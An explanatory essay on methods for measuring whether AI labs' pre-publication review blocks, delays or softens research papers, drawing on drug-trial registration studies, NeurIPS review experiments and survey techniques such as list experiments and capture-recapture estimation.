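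## What measurements would show whether review changes anything?

A lab could measure how often review blocks, delays or alters papers by keeping a simple log, but the log would cover only papers that reach the reviewers. Finding out whether review also affects what researchers study and what readers learn would require measuring before papers reach the reviewers and comparing drafts with published papers.

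### The minimum log

The log should include every paper authors submit, even those they later withdraw. Reviewers should choose the outcome from a fixed list and record their reason on the day they decide, before anyone outside asks for it.

Each entry also needs the dates of submission, decision and release. If reviewers approve a paper in five days and then embargo it for six months, a log without the release date would show the five-day turnaround but not the six-month delay.

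The size of the change between the submitted and released versions is the hardest entry to get right. Counting changed words is easy but misleading. Replacing "dangers" with "risks" throughout a 9,000-word paper might change only ten words, while a longer edit might only tidy up the references. A better log would grade each change as wording only, a passage or some data removed, or a finding removed or reversed. Authors also revise their own papers while they wait, so the log should mark which changes the reviewers requested. If the lab keeps both versions, an outsider can check the grades later.

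### A lab with 800 submissions

Suppose a lab's researchers submit 800 papers in a year. The lab counts a paper as delayed if review holds it for more than 30 days, and publishes its totals only after every paper has a final outcome.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Released unchanged within 30 days | 500 | 62.5% |
| Altered, released within 30 days | 180 | 22.5% |
| Delayed but unchanged | 30 | 3.8% |
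| Altered and delayed | 50 | 6.3% |
| Blocked | 16 | 2.0% |
| Withdrawn by the authors before a decision | 24 | 3.0% |

Review blocked 2% of the papers, delayed 10% (80 papers) and altered 29% (230 papers). Fifty papers count as both altered and delayed.

To find the typical delay, the lab ranks the 760 released papers from the shortest wait to the longest. It released 300 within a week, 260 in the second week, 120 between days 15 and 30, 50 between days 31 and 90, and 30 later. The median falls between the 380th and 381st papers, in the second week, at perhaps ten days. The 90th percentile is the 684th paper, the fourth of those that waited more than 30 days, at perhaps 33 days, so about one in ten papers waited more than a month.

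These delay figures mean little without the blocking rate, because they leave out blocked papers and can make a strict lab look fast. If the lab had blocked its 30 slowest papers instead of releasing them late, the 90th percentile delay would have fallen below 30 days, while the number of blocked papers would have risen from 16 to 46.

The grades of alteration and the reasons for refusal matter as much as the totals. If 25 of the 230 altered papers lost a finding, review removed findings from more papers than it blocked. If reviewers cited weak science for nine refusals, trade secrets for five and possible misuse for two, the rate of refusals for possible misuse was 0.25%.

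### Two readings of a low refusal rate

A review log with a 2% refusal rate wouldn't show whether review hardly matters or authors have already removed whatever the reviewers dislike.

One way to separate the two is to have teams register each project in a couple of lines when it starts. Suppose the 800 papers came from 1,250 registered projects. Of the 1,000 projects unrelated to the lab's own products, 700 (70%) led to a submission. Of the 250 that tested those products for faults, only 100 (40%) did. At a 70% rate, there would have been 175, so 75 papers are missing, nearly five times as many as the reviewers blocked.

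Some of those 75 projects may have failed for ordinary reasons, so an investigator would need to ask the teams what happened. The register should also go to someone with no say over approvals. If the legal team reads it, researchers may censor themselves when they register.

Withdrawals are also worth measuring, because authors respond to their chances of acceptance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, either of two committees could accept a paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that authors withdrew 118 of the experiment's 882 papers after seeing the first reviews. The withdrawal rate was 45% higher for papers outside the experiment, probably because their authors had only one chance of acceptance.

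Leaving out withdrawn papers can also create a false trend. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) covers nine years of reviews at ICLR, another leading AI conference, where authors withdrew 25.3% of papers in 2025. Among papers that received a decision, estimated disagreement between pairs of reviewers seemed to rise each year, but about two-thirds of that rise disappeared when the analysis included withdrawn papers. A lab's refusal rate could fall in the same misleading way if authors started withdrawing papers at a reviewer's first objection.

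Authors' forecasts can reveal changes made before submission that leave no other trace. At submission, a survey team could ask each author how likely reviewers are to approve the draft unchanged, and how likely they would have been to approve the draft the author would have written without review. An author who answers 90% and 40% has probably already cut something. The gap is more useful than either figure because researchers tend to be overconfident, which should inflate both answers and partly cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. In 2021, NeurIPS authors put their chance of acceptance at a median of about 70%, when the real rate was about 26%.

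A low refusal rate probably does mean that review changes little if the forecasts show no gap, few authors withdraw, and sensitive projects produce papers at the normal rate.

### What a complete register revealed about antidepressants

Medicine already has a register of this kind. American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They specify their methods in advance and later report the results those methods produced. Turner, Matthews and colleagues searched the medical journals for each of 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

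| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive, but only 51% of the trials in the FDA's files were positive. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials for each drug, every drug beat a placebo, but the overall effect was 32% larger in the published data than in the FDA's.

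The 23 unpublished trials resemble papers that a company blocks or that authors never submit. The 11 rewritten ones resemble altered papers, and they are harder to spot because nothing seems to be missing. In nine, the article left out the disappointing result on the measure the company had chosen in advance, and in the other two it gave more prominence to a better result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which covers 105 depression trials, identifies a subtler change in five articles on negative trials. These articles acknowledged the negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked, a change that a log would miss if it graded only changes to the findings.

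Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. A register can show that a paper is missing, but not why. An AI lab would therefore need a review log as well as a register, to show whether reviewers blocked the paper.

A register would also work less well for much AI research. In a drug trial, the company fixes the main measure beforehand, whereas the question in an AI project may change before there are any results. Registration would suit planned tests best, such as an evaluation of how often a new model deceives its users, because the team could name the measure before seeing the result.

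### If no paper was blocked

A lab that reviews 300 papers and blocks none may still have a true blocking rate above zero, since it may have had no difficult papers that year. If each paper has a chance *p* of being blocked, the chance of blocking none of *n* papers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 papers.

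The bound is loose for small labs. With 60 papers and no refusals, the true rate could still be 5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for drug side effects, but warns readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a lab records its refusals as "changes requested", a count of zero refusals is wrong no matter how many papers it covers.

The calculation also assumes every paper is equally likely to be blocked. If only 20 of the 300 papers dealt with the lab's own products, the upper bound for those 20 is about 14%. Many harmless papers can make a lab look tolerant without showing how it treats the few that might embarrass it.

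Finding no blocked papers is also stronger evidence when the auditor has checked nearly every paper, as *Missing data as data* explains. If an auditor checked 300 papers drawn at random from a year's 800 and found none blocked, the lab probably blocked no more than six that year. An auditor who checked all 800 would know the year's total, and would need the bound only to estimate the risk to future papers.

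### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Outsiders usually know of some blocked papers but not how many they have missed. If they have two separate lists of cases, they can estimate the total by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of cases on both. Binette and Steorts (2021) give this formula in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*.

Suppose newspapers have reported 20 blocked papers and a confidential survey finds 15, including five of those 20. The survey found a quarter of the papers the newspapers reported. If its 15 papers are also a quarter of all blocked papers, the total is 60. The two lists contain 30 different papers, so another 30 would remain unknown.

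This works only if being on one list doesn't make a paper more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose 60 papers were blocked but only 20 have leaked. One journalist lists 15 of the leaked papers and another lists 12, with nine on both lists. The formula gives 15 × 12 / 9 = 20. That is the number of leaked papers, so the estimate leaves out the other 40. If the second journalist had copied those 12 from the first, all of them would be on both lists and the estimate would fall to 15.

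Lists from different sources can have a similar problem. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. Embarrassing AI papers are probably more likely to reach both newspapers and surveys than papers about a training method. Binette and Steorts describe a case where some people are much easier to find than others and two lists together cover 20% of the population. The resulting estimate is only five-ninths of the true number. Adding a third list reduces the error considerably, but the data can't show whether the remaining assumptions hold.

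The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the overlap is too small, either because researchers who have spoken to a newspaper are afraid to answer a survey as well, or because an investigator fails to recognise that two anonymous accounts describe one paper. With four matches in the first example instead of five, the estimate would rise from 60 to 75.

The formula's estimate is unreliable when few flags overlap, as with the ethics flags in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment (23 and 22, with three in common). It gives about 169 problem papers among the 882, but one more match would have cut that to 127. Reviewers also flag papers that turn out to have no ethical problem, so the formula would count many false cases.

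The public lists of blocked AI papers mostly draw on the same few newspaper investigations and court filings, so multiplying their counts together would not produce a credible estimate.

### Asking researchers without exposing them

A survey would provide a more independent list if researchers felt safe answering it. A *list experiment* lets them report a refusal indirectly. The survey team randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams last year" and "I reviewed papers for a conference". The other group sees the same four plus "My employer refused to let me publish a paper". Respondents in both groups report only how many of the statements are true.

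If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.02, the difference of 0.12 suggests that 12% of the researchers have had a paper refused. Nobody can tell which ones, unless someone answers "five" and so admits that every statement applies, including the sensitive one. According to Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, the method assumes that respondents count the sensitive statement truthfully and that its presence does not change their answers about the others. If some people still hide the truth, the estimate is generally biased, as *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) points out.

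Roberts and St. John (2014), in *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, used a survey of this kind with British academic biologists. Their estimates ranged from about 0% for inventing data to more than 68% for inappropriate co-authorship, and were similar to or better than those from direct questions.

Low precision is a serious drawback of this method. If each group has 300 people and answers typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is 16 percentage points either way, so a result of 12% would be compatible with zero. Asking the same 600 people directly would give a margin of less than three points, though some would lie.

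*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that dishonest answers usually shifted the results of direct questions by less than ten points. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is more accurate than a direct question only if lying shifts the direct result by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points.

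That is a high bar for blocked papers. If 5% of researchers had had a paper refused and all of them denied it, a direct question would give an answer of zero, which is useless but only five points off. A list experiment with 1,000 people would typically be off by more. The method therefore makes most sense for a survey across many companies, or for a common experience such as softening a paper before review.

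Aronow and colleagues show how to improve precision by asking people both directly and through the list. They count everyone who directly admits to a refusal and use the list only to estimate how many of the others are hiding one. Suppose 6% admit it and, among the remaining 94%, the difference between the groups is 0.06. The total is then 6% plus 6% of 94%, or 11.6%. This method assumes that nobody invents a refusal. It also means that people who answer the direct question honestly lose the protection of the list.

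### Comparing the submitted and released versions

Even an accurate count of altered papers doesn't show whether readers learn anything different. To test this, an auditor could take 100 altered papers and ask outside experts to compare the versions from before and after review, without knowing which is which. The experts would say which version makes the company's product look worse and which version's results would be easier to reproduce.

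If reviewers had no tendency to soften papers, the experts should choose the submitted version as more critical about half the time. By chance, they would choose it for 60 or more of the 100 papers only about 3% of the time, so 70 would be strong evidence of softening.

Softening a paper can also make it more accurate, since some drafts exaggerate. The experts should therefore also judge which version better fits the evidence. Google said its lawyers edited Nicholas Carlini's paper because it used legal terms inaccurately. Independent lawyers could have quickly checked that claim by comparing the two versions.

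People who see two versions side by side may notice differences that an ordinary reader wouldn't care about. In a separate test, each expert could read only one version and summarize its main finding. If the summaries agree, the edits probably made little difference to what readers learned.

### Giving one paper to two panels

Duplicate review shows how much an outcome depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, NeurIPS sent about 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in the final analysis (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In the larger 2021 experiment, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that each committee would have rejected about half the papers the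 other accepted.

A lab could do the same with a random tenth of its papers. In the invented lab, two panels that each altered 29% of papers at random would disagree on about 41% of them. A disagreement rate near 41% would therefore mean that whether a paper was altered depended almost entirely on which panel reviewed it.

Refusals are too rare for this test. Two panels that each refused 2% of papers at random would still agree on 96% of them, so high agreement wouldn't show that their refusals were consistent. In a tenth of 800 papers, each panel would also refuse only one or two. NeurIPS had a similar result when two committees each chose a few papers for talks. One chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. To test its refusals, a lab would have to include extra papers on contentious subjects.

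Some methods take less work than duplicating reviews, but they have weaknesses. Huang estimated disagreement from ordinary review scores and got 21.9%, compared with the 26.6% that the 2021 experiment found among papers that reached a decision. *APRES* (2026) reports that language models can be more consistent reviewers than people, but consistent reviewers can all make the same mistake. Two panels told to protect the company's chatbot might agree perfectly, so the second panel should include outsiders.

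### Before and after a rule change

A rule change allows a before-and-after comparison. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. By then, leading journals had begun to require trial registration and Congress had made it a legal requirement. The share of negative trials that companies published as negative rose from 11% to 47%.

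The rules probably caused much of the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have had the same effect. The newer group also included only 15 negative trials. Five of the six that were never published tested the same drug, so one company's decisions strongly affected the result.

A comparison group helps separate a rule's effect from other changes. For Google's sensitive-topics review, an investigator with the logs could compare papers on the listed subjects with papers on other subjects, before and after June 2020. If the share of papers altered rose from 20% to 35% for listed subjects and from 20% to 24% for the others, the rule would account for about 11 of the 15 points. Authors might avoid the rule by describing their papers differently, so the investigator should classify papers by their content rather than by the authors' labels.

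A lab could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing half of its low-risk projects and telling those teams at the start that the communications department would not review their papers. If they wrote noticeably franker papers than the other teams, review would be the likely cause. Because teams would know from the start whether they faced this review, the difference would include the effect of any self-censorship. No lab would try this with dangerous findings, but most papers don't contain any.

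### How a lab could game the measures, and who could check

| Measure | How someone could game it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked and altered shares | Ask for changes in chat before submission; leave refusals "pending"; count blog posts as papers | An auditor who compares the log with a sample of emails and interviews authors |
| Delay | Restart the clock whenever authors resubmit | An outside body that receives the dates automatically |
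| Size of change | Have authors cut the draft before they upload it | An auditor with access to earlier saved drafts |
| Registered projects | Register late, or so vaguely that any result fits | An outside registry, using computing records to find unregistered work |
| Withdrawals | Delete withdrawn papers from the log | An auditor who asks authors about missing entries |
| Forecasts and list experiments | Tell staff how to answer, or warn them not to | A university team that keeps the answers from the company |
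| Upper bound after no refusals | Select harmless papers for the sample | An auditor who draws the sample |
| Estimate from two lists | Omit matches to raise the total, or use related lists to lower it | Independent researchers with access to both lists |
| Comparison of versions | Choose mild cases or friendly readers | An auditor who selects both |
| Duplicate review | Tell the panels which papers are in the test | Outside organisers, who keep the selection secret as NeurIPS did in 2021 |
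| Before and after | Rush sensitive papers out before the rule begins, or choose a flattering start date | Researchers who publish their analysis plan first |

Drug companies have shown that people can comply with a disclosure rule and still hide a result. Turner and colleagues describe two negative trials that appeared only in a combined article, which used a different method of analysis and reported a positive result. A count of published trials would have included both. An AI lab could similarly put a model's poor test result in a long report with a favorable summary, so an auditor should look for the result itself.

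An outside body could hold a digital fingerprint of each submitted file so that a lab couldn't later swap in a milder draft undetected. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the text but no longer matches if anyone changes the file. It would not help if the author had softened the paper before submitting it, so the auditor also needs to interview people.

METR's staff at Anthropic already have access similar to employees', so they or evaluators with similar access could check a log without taking secrets outside the lab. Their current agreements cover evaluating models and safety practices, and would need to cover research papers too. The auditor should also be free to publish the totals without the lab's approval, because otherwise the audit would itself be subject to pre-publication review.

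A legal duty to report would need enforcement. Turner and colleagues note that American regulators had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected from trial sponsors who broke the disclosure rules.
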